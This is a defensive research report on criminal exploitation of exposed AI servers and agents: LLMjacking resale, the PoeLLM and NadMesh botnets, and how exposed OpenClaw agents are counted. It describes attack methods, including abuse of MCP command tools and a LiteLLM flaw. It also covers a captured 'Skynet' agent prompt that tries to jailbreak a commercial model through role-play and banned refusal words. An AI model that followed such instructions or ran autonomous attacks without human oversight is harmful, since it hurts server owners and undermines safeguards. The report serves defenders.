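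2. Two to eight hours after a server appeared in public scan results, on average, machines linked to a website called silver.inc tested it. They tried placeholder keys, listed the models and checked the quality of the answers.
3. The website sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency.

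Cohen and Fogel traced the website to a person using the name Hecker, partly because its administration page displayed that name. The link between the tests and the shop is fairly well supported, but not all 35,000 sessions came from the shop. By late January about 60% of the traffic came from what Pillar Security considers a different group, which was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and command lines. That group probably saw the model only as a way into the rest of the network.

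Stolen company accounts supply a more lucrative part of the market for stolen AI access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers a November report by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, which responded to several such thefts in 2026. Some victims' charges passed $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. One group breaks in, and another runs what Google calls an LLM mixer, a service that pools stolen access and resells it.

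One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a request. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month, so a victim's loss is not a reliable measure of a thief's income.

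Some intruders resell access to AI models from the victim's own cloud. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who set up public relays there for several leading models. The intruder also installed a backdoor that sent its instructions to a model and ran the resulting commands on the machine. This backdoor is close to an agent built as a bot from the start rather than hijacked from an owner.

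These victims were companies with large cloud accounts. Malware has also stolen keys from personal agents by copying OpenClaw configuration files, but nobody has published a case that traces such a key from an agent to a mixer. The operator of the NadMesh botnet does seem to value keys above machines. Researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) concluded that the target is "not the host itself, but the cloud credentials".

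The clearest sign of LLMjacking is the bill, although it can arrive late. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* also lists bursts of usage and logins from countries where the account holder doesn't operate. Thieves may begin with requests too small to set off an alert, and Sysdig's Crystal Morin told IT Brew that moderate use can go unnoticed.

### What a two-core server is worth

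The prices in these reports allow a rough comparison, as of early 2026, for a rented two-core server, which is about the right size for one personal agent.

Monero's network issues 0.6 coins roughly every two minutes, or about 12,960 in a 30-day month, and miners earn them in proportion to the calculations they contribute. If the server manages 1,000 calculations a second, the whole network manages 5 billion, and a coin sells for $400, the server earns one five-millionth of the coins, or 0.0026 coins a month, worth about $1. Limiting the miner to half the processor's capacity reduces this to about 50 cents. These are round assumptions, but even if the real income were five times higher, it would be only about $5 a month. At full capacity, a botnet of 3,400 such servers, roughly PoeLLM's size, would bring in about $3,500 a month.

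The stored model key is worth much more. If the owner has limited spending on it to $100 a month, a thief could sell that usage for $40 to $60 at silver.inc's January 2026 discounts, at least forty times the income from mining. Without a limit, the thief could sell more until the owner or the provider cancelled the key. An open model server on the same machine would add little, because two cores without a graphics processor can run only small, slow models.

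The server's address and its ability to send mail are harder to price because the reports on PCPJack and Kimwolf give no rates. Either would earn more than mining if it brought in over a dollar a month. A server that sent 1,000 messages a day would send 30,000 a month, and a single successful fraud among them would bring in many times that dollar. But many hosting companies block outgoing mail from new servers, and a new server has no reputation with mail providers. The agent's connection to the owner's mailbox avoids both problems, so it is probably worth more to a fraudster than the server's own ability to send.

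Criminals still mine cryptocurrency on hijacked servers because mining needs no buyer and can run alongside the other jobs. A criminal who has already copied the keys risks little by adding a miner, though the busy processor may lead the owner to check the server.

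## Which botnets have recruited servers that run AI software?

In 2026 two botnets, PoeLLM and NadMesh, searched for servers that run AI software. PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 machines and mines cryptocurrency on them. Mining earns about a dollar a month on a small server, so it is profitable only across thousands of machines, and operators automate the search for new ones. NadMesh collects cloud keys, and nobody outside the operation knows how many machines it controls. Decoy servers have also caught a miner and an attack agent, but neither has a known victim.

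An earlier operator wanted graphics processors. The Hacker News reports that in April 2026 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found somebody taking over exposed copies of ComfyUI, an image-generation program. The operator mined two cryptocurrencies on these machines and set up a proxy for resale.

### Akamai's peer-to-peer miner

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, found the half-speed Monero miner through a decoy that imitates a language-model server, and had described it publicly by June 2026. The attacker sent requests to Ollama's usual port and to the function for creating a custom model. In one request, the attacker asked the model to download and run an installer. In another, the attacker put code in the custom model's template, the pattern that Ollama uses to assemble each prompt.

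Akamai doesn't name a flaw in Ollama that would have made either request work. A model server on its own returns text and has no tool for running scripts, so a plain installation probably wouldn't have run anything. The attacker may have known of a flaw or hoped that some of the servers were connected to an agent with shell access.

Akamai analyzed what the program does when it runs, so its behavior is better documented than how it gets onto servers. The program unpacks XMRig, an open-source Monero miner, and a second program that sends the miner's traffic through a peer-to-peer network. This hides the machine's contact with a mining pool from firewalls.

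The malware can run commands with the rights of whichever account runs Ollama. It adds its restart job to the administrator's schedule, which an ordinary account can't change, so running Ollama under a limited account should block that step. A reboot would remove the copy that the job restarts, since that copy exists only in memory, but would leave the server open to the same attack.

Akamai does not say how many victims there are. The program is labeled "core-node-01", which Akamai takes as a sign of a larger network, but an attacker could use that label for a single node. Akamai says an infected machine's memory may hold a list of its peers. Such a list would be the natural way to measure the network's size, but Akamai did not publish one.

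### NadMesh

The researcher German Fernandez documented the NadMesh malware in June 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026). In early July, XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, saw it spreading widely across the internet. The name comes from a phrase in the source code, "n4d mesh controller", according to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026).

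NadMesh finds its victims automatically. A script searches Shodan for machines running ComfyUI, Ollama and several other AI programs, then puts their addresses in a queue. Bots fetch addresses from the queue, look for open services, attack the ones they recognize and report back. Every five minutes, another script sends more scans to the parts of the internet that have recently produced results. If the queue is empty, a bot scans a random range of addresses.

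QiAnXin XLab says that AI services get the highest priority, but in the queue it describes, they come second, after machines from the past week that already looked vulnerable, whatever software those machines run.

The method at the top of NadMesh's attack list is specific to AI. It targets servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a language model use tools on another machine. Some owners run MCP servers that accept requests from anyone. A NadMesh bot connects to such a server as a model's software would, requests a list of its tools, and calls one that runs commands. The owner installed that tool to run commands, so there is no flaw to patch. The bot also doesn't have to trick a model, because none is involved.

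Once on a machine, the malware collects cloud keys, access tokens for Kubernetes (software that manages large groups of containers) and a list of the AI models available there. It also installs three ways back in, including an SSH login key, so removing one still leaves the attacker with access through the other two. QiAnXin XLab does not describe a cryptocurrency miner in the malware.

The Hacker News notes that some of the models in the inventories are tagged "cloud", which suggests that they run on somebody else's hardware and that the server only passes requests along. If so, a thief could use a large model through even a two-core server with an open port.

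#### The operator's dashboard

QiAnXin XLab published screenshots of the operator's control panel from 10 July. According to The Hacker News, the panel's figures contradict each other. One counter showed 17,700 total deployments, while another showed 95,700 in the past 24 hours. The panel gave the number of active bots as 16 in one place and 12 in another. It listed 12,100 exploitable MCP services but only 21 MCP vulnerabilities, with none among the latest 100 reports from bots.

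A "deployment" is probably closer to an attempt than an infection. Twelve bots could have made all 95,700 if each made one every 11 seconds, which is easy for a program. But if even 1% of those deployments had recruited a machine that stayed under control, the panel would have shown about 950 bots. The count may also include the same address many times, because NadMesh drops a target as a suspected decoy only after ten deployments without a result.

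The panel also twice showed the same count of 3,811 different keys for Amazon's cloud service. Nobody has checked that figure. A small botnet could have collected that many, since one careless company's server can hold many keys, and a thief keeps the keys after losing control of the machine.

#### What XLab's sensors received

QiAnXin XLab also has its own sensors, which recorded the attacks that NadMesh sent them. The Hacker News gives these shares:

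| Target of the attack | Share of exploit traffic |
|---|---|
| Docker's control interface, left open | 30.31% |
| Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software | 22.28% |
| Weak passwords on Telnet, an old form of remote login | 10.36% |
| Redis, a database | 8.29% |
| Spring Cloud Gateway, through a flaw from 2022 | 6.48% |
| Apache Struts, through a flaw from 2017 | 4.15% |
| Command tools on MCP servers | below 0.78% |

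The first method on NadMesh's attack list made up less than 1% of its attacks, while attacks on Docker and Jenkins together made up more than half. NadMesh seeks out AI servers, but on the machines it finds, it mostly tries attacks that an administrator would have recognized years ago.

The small share for MCP depends on what the sensors imitate, which QiAnXin XLab doesn't specify. A bot calls a command tool only after a server has offered one, so sensors that rarely pose as MCP servers would rarely see the attack. But real MCP servers seldom offer a command tool either. Of the more than 21,000 reachable MCP services that Censys counted in early May, only about 90 advertised a tool that runs commands. On 39 of them, the tool had the exact name that NadMesh calls, so capturing them all would still have produced only a tiny botnet.

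The sensors also give the best outside indication of NadMesh's size. In the first week of July, the number of addresses they recorded spreading the malware rose from almost none to around 139 a day. This count misses bots that never attacked a sensor and may include the operator's own servers, but it suggests a botnet in the hundreds at that time, perhaps more. That fits QiAnXin XLab's description of an "early stage".

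#### Datadog's test

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, first ran the malware in isolation for two minutes with all outgoing connections blocked. The malware tried to connect 22,831 times to 742 different addresses without having received any orders. Cutting off the control server would therefore stop new orders and updates but not the scanning.

Datadog then built a closed network with a fake control server and a fake MCP server. The MCP server offered one tool, which claimed to run commands but did nothing. The malware requested the list of tools, called the one it found with a harmless test command, and reported the response to the fake control server. This independently confirmed that the version in circulation includes the MCP method. Datadog also saw the malware look for Ollama, ComfyUI and an image generator, but did not see it break into any of them.

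A laboratory run like this shows what the program can do to a server that answers in the right way, but not how many such servers the botnet found. Datadog also notes that its fake control server never issued a task, so the run did not show any attack that needs an order from the operator. By the time Datadog published on 20 August, the campaign had moved to a new server address.

### PoeLLM

The evidence of real victims is strongest for PoeLLM, because Black Lotus Labs, which found it, can see traffic between other people's machines. The lab is the research team of Lumen, a large network operator. In early June 2026, it was investigating attacks on Ivanti Sentry, a gateway that companies place in front of their internal systems. According to Help Net Security, one hijacked Sentry device contacted an unfamiliar server and soon afterwards began scanning for other vulnerable devices.

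That server led the team to a campaign that had been running since April. The campaign has infected more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Most of them appear to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which stores code.

The total covers about half a year. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm that summarized the findings, reports a peak of about 800 active servers a day. Owners may have cleaned or rebuilt many of the others, or the malware may have stopped working on them. At a dollar each, 800 small servers would earn about $800 a month, although any with graphics processors would earn more.

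#### The LiteLLM flaw

In May, the operator began scanning the internet for the default ports of LiteLLM and Gotenberg. When a LiteLLM server responded, an attacking machine sent a request that made the server download the malware. Black Lotus Labs matched the request to CVE-2026-42271.

This flaw was in a function for testing a connection to an MCP server. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) explains that LiteLLM would run whatever command the request contained without checking whether the user had the right role. Attackers would normally still have had to log in, but Ankura reports that they combined the flaw with a second one, CVE-2026-48710, and so needed no account. If the owner had never set a master key, they probably didn't need the second flaw.

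LiteLLM's developers fixed CVE-2026-42271 in April, in version 1.83.7. The scanning began in May, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited in June. Owners who installed the April update were therefore probably safe from this route before the campaign used it widely. The botnet was still infecting new machines when Black Lotus Labs published its findings about six months later.

There is less evidence about the other programs. Tom's Hardware notes that Black Lotus Labs did not explain how the attackers got into servers running Ollama, Gotenberg or Gitea. A hijacked server that runs Ollama may have been hijacked through something other than Ollama.

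#### An address hidden in a poem

Each infected machine finds its control server by reading a poem on GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the text and uses a built-in dictionary to convert each one to a number. The four numbers form the server's internet address. To move the botnet to a new server, the operator edits the poem, and the infected machines work out the new address.

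By the time the report appeared, the operator had moved PoeLLM to a new control server 11 times, and three of the 12 servers were still active. Ankura says some of the 12 appear to have been hacked routers. Blocking one address therefore achieves little, and few owners would want to block GitHub on a server that downloads code from it.

The arrangement also helped the researchers. GitHub keeps the date and content of every edit, so they could see that the first poem went up on 13 April. The operator never changed the positions of the words, so anyone who has taken the malware apart can read the next address as soon as it appears.

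No language model processes the poem. TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'* calls the method "adversarial poetry", but that phrase usually refers to verse that bypasses a model's safety training, as Tom's Hardware points out.

#### What the infected servers do

PoeLLM installs two miners and connects them to Kryptex, a Russian mining service. Contact with Kryptex was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common. The malware also gives the operator a command line on each machine and uses the machine to find and attack new victims. More recently, groups of bots have begun targeting SSH ports and other login pages, which the researchers interpret as an early experiment in guessing passwords from many addresses at once.

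Black Lotus Labs believes that the operator is motivated by money and, with moderate confidence, that they are Italian. It credits the botnet's growth to the range of software attacked. An operator who exploits only one or two flaws may run out of servers to infect. The team told The Register that an earlier compromise of LiteLLM's supply chain had reached roughly 2,500 victims.

LiteLLM gateways often hold keys for several paid models, so an attacker who can run commands on one should gain far more from the keys than from its processor. Neither Help Net Security nor Tom's Hardware reports that PoeLLM stole keys. The operator may have ignored them, but this would be hard to tell from network traffic, because copying a few keys produces very little compared with months of mining.

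### Symantec's "Skynet" capture

In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent its complete instructions to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an open model server. Symantec published the capture on 21 October. The agent's autonomous mode, which its operators named Skynet, let it run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, or more than 11 days at ten seconds a step.

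In that time it was supposed to find vulnerable servers, break in through common web software, copy databases and passwords, install miners, and later reinfect the same machines. According to Help Net Security, the instructions were meant to get a commercial model to cooperate by presenting reading password files as ordinary programming work, giving the model the role of a devoted companion, and forbidding words that usually appear in a refusal.

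A day later, a request from a different address asked the decoy to decode a string containing a script that installs a Monero miner. The script was written to look for folders belonging to a video program found in smart-camera gateways and home-automation systems, and to hide the miner there. As in Akamai's case, the sender seems to have assumed that whatever answered could run commands. The decoy stored the script without running it.

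#### What a decoy that ran nothing can prove

The capture is strong evidence of what the operators wanted because the working instructions came directly from them. It also shows that such operators look for open model servers and use the ones they find. Decoys run by Zenity Labs received similar instructions in March, and Sysdig has reported an attack tool running on an exposed Ollama server.

There is no record of what followed the instructions. A real model might have refused them, as Gemini did when bandcampro asked for a program that would infect a network. Symantec received the roughly 74 tools as definitions, which a model needs in order to choose between them, and the decoy ran none of the tools requested. The limit of 100,000 steps is a setting, and nobody saw the agent take even a few dozen.

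The decoy's traffic does not help to count victims either. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but they came from anyone who was scanning, and most were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed files. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* acknowledges that Symantec gave no number of attackers or compromised victims, but also says the agent installed miners and stole credentials, which the capture can't support.

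The design implies two groups of victims. The attackers use one group's open models for planning, at the owners' expense, while the attackers' own modules scan and break into the other group's servers (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A model owner might see a busy graphics processor or a large bill, but would find no malware on the server, and the server would send none of the attack traffic.

An attacker's own machine can provide more evidence than a decoy. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026) describes an exposed server that Google's researchers found running a group of agents called exploit_agent. The agents compared popular web programs before and after an update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. The server also held data stolen from victims, so somebody had used it to break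 into real systems. But it held ordinary attack scripts as well, so the data doesn't show which thefts the agents carried out.

Microsoft (2026) reported in August that its recent investigations inside victims' networks had found activity against a LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI software. Three cases are too few to indicate how common such attacks are, but they show that attackers also target this software outside decoys.

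### Why the victims are mostly ordinary servers

PoeLLM and NadMesh are examples of form (b), in which the attacker breaks in through exposed software and installs malware. Akamai's attacker was attempting the same. Symantec's capture is an example of form (c), the theft of model access, as is a case in Google's November report. In that case, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of model requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. Form (a), in which the agent itself takes the orders, has no comparable case. ClawSwarm is the closest, but its operators have given no known hostile order.

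This is what one would expect from an operator who wants to recruit many machines. An unpatched LiteLLM server responds to the same request in the same way every time, and a scanner can find thousands of them by their port. An agent may refuse or misunderstand planted instructions, or lose them when it cleans up its notes. An operator can also build on decades of existing tools for attacking servers, which is how NadMesh came to use a flaw from 2017 alongside one from 2026.

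The record is probably also skewed by how it is collected. Akamai and Symantec run decoys that imitate model servers, and Black Lotus Labs looks for machines that contact known control servers. Neither method would detect an agent that fetches its instructions from a web page every half hour. The absence of form (a) from these reports is therefore good evidence against a large, noisy botnet of hijacked agents, but only weak evidence against a small, quiet one.

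Personal agents were not the main target of either botnet. NadMesh does not look up OpenClaw on Shodan, and the ports that QiAnXin XLab lists for NadMesh do not include the usual port of OpenClaw's gateway. The list does include SSH and Docker's control interface. A rented server that runs OpenClaw can therefore join NadMesh through a weak SSH password, and the malware would then search it for keys, including any the owner stored there for the agent.

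## How many agents have been taken over?

No reliable count of hijacked AI agents seems to exist. The figures in the news, from about 21,000 to more than 600,000, are mostly counts of OpenClaw installations that a stranger could reach over the internet. Black Lotus Labs could count PoeLLM's 3,400 servers because it saw their traffic, but nobody with similar access to personal agents' traffic appears to have published a number.

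### Installed, exposed, vulnerable, compromised

News coverage tends to confuse the numbers of installed, exposed, vulnerable and compromised agents. Installed agents are all the copies that people run. An exposed agent accepts connections from the public internet, a vulnerable one has a flaw or setting that would let an attacker in, and a compromised one has already let an attacker in. An agent that runs a malicious skill is compromised even if its panel was never public, so a compromised agent isn't necessarily an exposed one.

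The number of OpenClaw installations is little more than a guess. Beardslee cites an estimate by the security company Sentra of more than 300,000 users within two months of the launch. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports 360,000 GitHub stars by late April, but people can star a project without installing it. Beardslee also reports that Noma Security found OpenClaw with privileged access at 53% of its business customers, while Token Security found employees running it without approval at 22% of its own. Both percentages count companies, and a single employee using OpenClaw can be enough for a company to be included.

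SecurityScorecard published several estimates in February of how many OpenClaw instances were vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of the deployments SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable. SecurityScorecard's first report also found that attackers could remotely run commands on 12,812 of 40,214 instances, or 32%. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, which matches the 15,200 out of 42,900 that Beardslee quotes.

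*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which checked the first report against OpenClaw's code, adds that 78% of the instances still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot. Versions with those names predate the fix for the one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253, so 63% looks too low for that flaw.

### How an internet scan counts

A scanner tries to connect to every ordinary internet address, usually on OpenClaw's default port, 18789. An open port shows only that some program answers there, so the scanner identifies OpenClaw by requesting the page and comparing its title, icon or security certificate with known examples. It does not log in, and Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) notes that most of the panels it found required a token.

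Small differences in search method change the count. Censys looked for two page titles, "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it missed panels with the project's third name, which had appeared a day earlier. SecurityScorecard matched three icons from different stages of the project, along with certificates and domain names. It found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, so it probably counted some machines more than once.

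Scans also miss agents. A control panel behind a tunnel may not show up at all, and Censys had no figure for how many owners used tunnels. Scans are also less complete on unusual ports. Durumeric (2025) estimates that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten most common ports but 62% across all 65,000. The scanning company Modat found 1,487 machines that announced the agent through mDNS, a protocol for advertising services to nearby devices. On 28 January it could open the control panel on only 88 of them.

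The count also depends on the period it covers. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security, scanned the default port every day from 27 January to 8 February. Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the total of more than 30,000 included every distinct instance seen on any of those days, so a server started on Monday and deleted on Tuesday stayed in the total. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* says the number climbed from 679 to 31,674, which reads as though all 31,674 were online at the end.

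Decoys can also inflate a count, because a good one looks like a real panel. In August, Censys removed some industrial devices from its figures after deciding they were probably not real. The OpenClaw counts include no such correction.

### The OpenClaw figures side by side

The table leaves out a map, widely shared early on, that was said to show OpenClaw installations. Cruz found that it showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

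The first of the three figures is SecurityScorecard's highest number, which Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The second comes from a VentureBeat interview, carried by Claw Times, in which Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks searched Censys's database live. For the third, CyberDesserts searched the same database and published the query in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

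| Date in 2026 | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Panels with either of two page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | 31,674 | Bitsight, in TechTarget | Distinct instances, added up over 13 days |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Instances on 28,663 addresses |
| By 18 February | 42,900 | SecurityScorecard, in Beardslee | Addresses with a panel |
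| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Instances, method not explained |
| 18 February | Over 312,000 | Shodan search, in Cheek | Anything with port 18789 open |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Maor, in Claw Times | Results of a live search, query not given |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Hosts recognized as OpenClaw and scanned since the previous day |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys, in Help Net Security | Exposed panels |
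| By 13 October | Over 54,000 | Censys, in ClawBeat | Exposed panels, scan date not given |

The April figure comes from Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), which also reports that Censys saw two exposed panels on 11 January. The October figure is the newest available but less reliable, because it comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an Axios article.

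Counts from the same database can differ widely. Maor's count in late March was about eight times what CyberDesserts found within days of it. More than 400,000 servers are unlikely to have disappeared in a week. The most likely explanation is that Maor's search was looser, since CyberDesserts counted only machines that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and scanned very recently.

CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. That conclusion is doubtful because the two companies scan differently, and the figures based on Censys's data rose from 21,639 in January to 63,070 in March. Those figures seem to have fallen only later, by roughly a third between April and October, if ClawBeat's number is right.

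The count could fall without any hijacked machines recovering. CyberDesserts points out that when an owner closes the port, the machine drops out of the scan but the software keeps running, as does any malware on the machine.

The largest number comes from a public list of exposed installations. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) gave the list's size as 250,586, and *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) later gave 605,904. Censys found only 267,915 addresses in July for all 44 AI products it tracks. Each entry on the list has an activity status, so the list probably keeps servers that have since gone offline.

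### Ollama: 175,000 hosts, or 23,000

The count of exposed Ollama servers has the same problem, but the published data are detailed enough to break it down. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS (SentinelOne's research team) and Censys, recorded 175,108 distinct hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, produced nearly 76% of all observations. The size of that core is more relevant to an attacker who wants a model that stays online.

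The share of hosts on home connections depends on how the networks are classified. By type of network operator, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include household internet providers. Under a second scheme, telecom and residential networks made up 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. The two schemes left 16% to 19% of hosts unclassified. Home IP addresses often change, so one home computer may have been counted as several of the 175,108 hosts.

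FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that Trend Micro found about 230,000 servers that seemed to host Ollama at some point between September and December 2025, but confirmed only about 113,000 of them with a status query.

SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts in its scan advertised tool calling, which it describes as the ability to execute code. The scan did not test whether anything on those machines would carry out a model's requests. None of these figures is a count of hijacked servers.

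### How 30,000 exposed agents became 30,000 compromised ones

On 19 February, Cheek, the Flare researcher, wrote of "over 30,000 exposed instances, with confirmed malicious activity including API key theft", and also mentioned malware shared through Telegram. The figure covers exposed instances, and Cheek doesn't say how many were compromised.

In VPNCentral's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks*, the sentence became "Over 30,000 compromised setups spread stealers via Telegram channels". The article's question-and-answer section gives the number of instances hit as "Over 30,000 confirmed". The word "confirmed" originally described the malicious activity, but here it describes the number. The new wording also turns the victims into distributors of malware, which would make them a botnet, and Cheek had described nothing of the kind. VPNCentral quotes a Flare advisory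 but may have worked from an intermediate report. Cheek's headline about "widespread" exploitation also made the misreading easier.

The 312,000 figure is even less reliable. Cheek got it from a Shodan search for the port number and called the results OpenClaw instances, although other programs can use that port. VPNCentral repeated the figure as "exposed units".

SecurityScorecard's breach figure changed in a similar way. The company matched 549 of its exposed instances with "prior breach activity", which Infosecurity Magazine took to mean that attackers were already getting into systems through OpenClaw. But the breach activity, like the bad address records in DataDome's study, may date from before the owner installed the agent. The independent check of the report found the correlation unverifiable. Three days later, Constantinescu reported tens of thousands of deployments linked to breached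 infrastructure or known malicious addresses. A looser matching rule would explain this jump better than a surge in break-ins that no one described.

### What would count hijacked agents

Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns network owners about infected machines, uses the label "population" for a count of reachable devices that involves no security check. According to its *Dashboard overview*, it reports data from scans, decoys and sinkholes separately.

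The most direct way to count bots from outside is a sinkhole. Defenders redirect the traffic of infected machines from the attacker's server to one of their own and record which machines connect. Shadowserver says that this work helps authorities notify millions of victims a day. An agent under prompt-level control may fetch its instructions from an ordinary web page, in which case the access logs of the company hosting the page provide an equivalent record. GitHub, for example, could presumably see every server that fetched PoeLLM's poem.

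The attacker's own records can be an even better source, when somebody finds them. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who left a server open to the internet. The server's logs recorded scans of millions of targets and more than 900 successful break-ins, so fewer than one target in a thousand was broken into. The operator used OpenClaw and Claude Code to help run the attack, but the victims were not agents. An operator's records can also mislead, as the contradictory figures on NadMesh's dashboard show.

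Hosting companies may be best placed to estimate how many agents have been taken over. In SecurityScorecard's February data, Alibaba Cloud hosted 45% of exposed OpenClaw instances and DigitalOcean hosted 24.5%, about 70% between them. Each company could compare the abuse complaints it receives about OpenClaw servers with those about its other customers. This would miss key theft that prompts no complaints, and staff would still have to determine whether the owner or an intruder was responsible for the abuse.

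A partial version of that comparison exists for attack tools. Shadowserver counted about 4,200 exposed copies of programs that let a model carry out attacks in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses that ran such programs sent traffic to Shadowserver's decoys. DataDome made a similar match for OpenClaw servers but only inferred that intruders controlled them.

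### Is there a defensible range?

Censys has counted between about 20,000 and 90,000 exposed OpenClaw panels at any one time since the end of January, going by the counts with a known method or date. The highest other figure worth considering is SecurityScorecard's 135,000.

The evidence supports only a very low minimum for the number of compromised agents. Hudson Rock examined one infected machine from which OpenClaw files had been stolen. Claw Times describes a 22 February listing on the criminal forum BreachForums that offered access to a chief executive's agent. Intruder (2026), a security company, says it observed real attacks, including credential theft, and that some malicious plug-ins enable "botnet recruitment". The malicious skills on ClawHub probably push the actual number well above these few cases.

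Exposure counts don't set an upper limit on the number of hijacked agents, because a skill, an email or a web page can take over an agent that no scanner has seen. Multiplying the number of installed agents by an attack success rate doesn't work either, because the number installed is a guess and no one has measured the success rate on real owners' agents. Skill downloads don't help, because they can far exceed the number of agents, as with ClawSwarm.

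The published evidence could fit either a few dozen hijacked agents or several thousand that steal quietly. If hundreds of thousands were sending spam or scanning, somebody would probably have noticed.

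## Which network restrictions limit a hijacked agent?

Network restrictions can limit what a hijacked agent does even if the owner doesn't know about the hijacking. Rules for incoming traffic control who can connect to the server, and rules for outgoing traffic control what it can contact. A bot needs outgoing traffic for nearly everything that makes it useful to an attacker, from fetching orders to sending spam.

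### Closing the way in

The incoming policy for a personal agent allows only the owner to connect, through a private tunnel and with a gateway token. The firewall blocks all other incoming connections, including those to the default ports that scanners try first, such as 18789 for OpenClaw's gateway. Help Net Security reports that PoeLLM's operator scanned mostly for ports 3000 and 4000, the defaults of Gotenberg and LiteLLM, so other software on the server needs the same restrictions.

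The token is useful even behind a tunnel because, according to OpenClaw, the gateway automatically approves new devices that connect from the server itself. The token is therefore the main safeguard against another program on the server registering as a device. It does little to stop a hijacked agent that can read the gateway's configuration file. Firewalls also keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer systems of internet addresses, so an owner who closes a port only for IPv4 may leave it open for IPv6.

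With the ports closed, an outsider can't open the control panel, try the login flaws, send LiteLLM the request that PoeLLM uses, or run free queries on an Ollama server. Closed ports also block large-scale scanning. In the eleven days from 28 December 2025, GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, saw two IP addresses open 80,469 sessions with its decoy model servers. They tested at least 73 model endpoints with harmless questions to see which ones answered.

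Closed ports don't keep out injected text, malicious skills or the one-click attack on an unpatched gateway. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) point out in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that injection needs no flaw in the software, only the model's tendency to carry out instructions.

Chat messages usually get past the firewall too. OpenClaw's exposure runbook treats every messaging channel as untrusted input and warns that approving a sender does not confine that person to a separate, limited area of the machine. Everyone the owner approves has the same power over the agent's tools.

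### Deny first, then list the exceptions

Servers can usually contact any address. On Google Cloud, for example, a built-in firewall rule allows outgoing traffic until the customer adds a rule to block it. An outbound allow-list lets the machine contact only a few named destinations.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper for running OpenClaw in a restricted environment, is a useful model because NVIDIA publishes its rules. The basic list in *Network Policies* allows five groups of destinations: NVIDIA's model service, ClawHub, OpenClaw's website, its documentation, and npm, a registry of software packages. Each rule also names the programs that may connect and the kinds of requests they may make. For instance, only the OpenClaw program can contact the documentation site, and it has read-only access. A miner that an intruder installs as a separate program therefore cannot connect even to the listed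 sites.

The basic list doesn't include GitHub or the chat services, so owners who need them have to add them. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies* allowed both and let any program on the machine contact Telegram, which would have helped malware that takes orders through a chat account. ClawHub is still on the list, but owners who aren't installing new skills should remove it because criminals have published malicious skills there.

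When the agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, NemoClaw blocks the connection and shows the owner the address, the port and the program that made the request. If the owner approves, the destination stays open for the rest of the session. This works well when somebody is at the keyboard, but an agent running at three in the morning will have to wait for approval. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) also say in *Silent Egress* that people usually can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is real. Approvals are probably most useful in the first week, when the owner is finding out what the agent needs. After that, the firewall can refuse and log connections to any unlisted destination.

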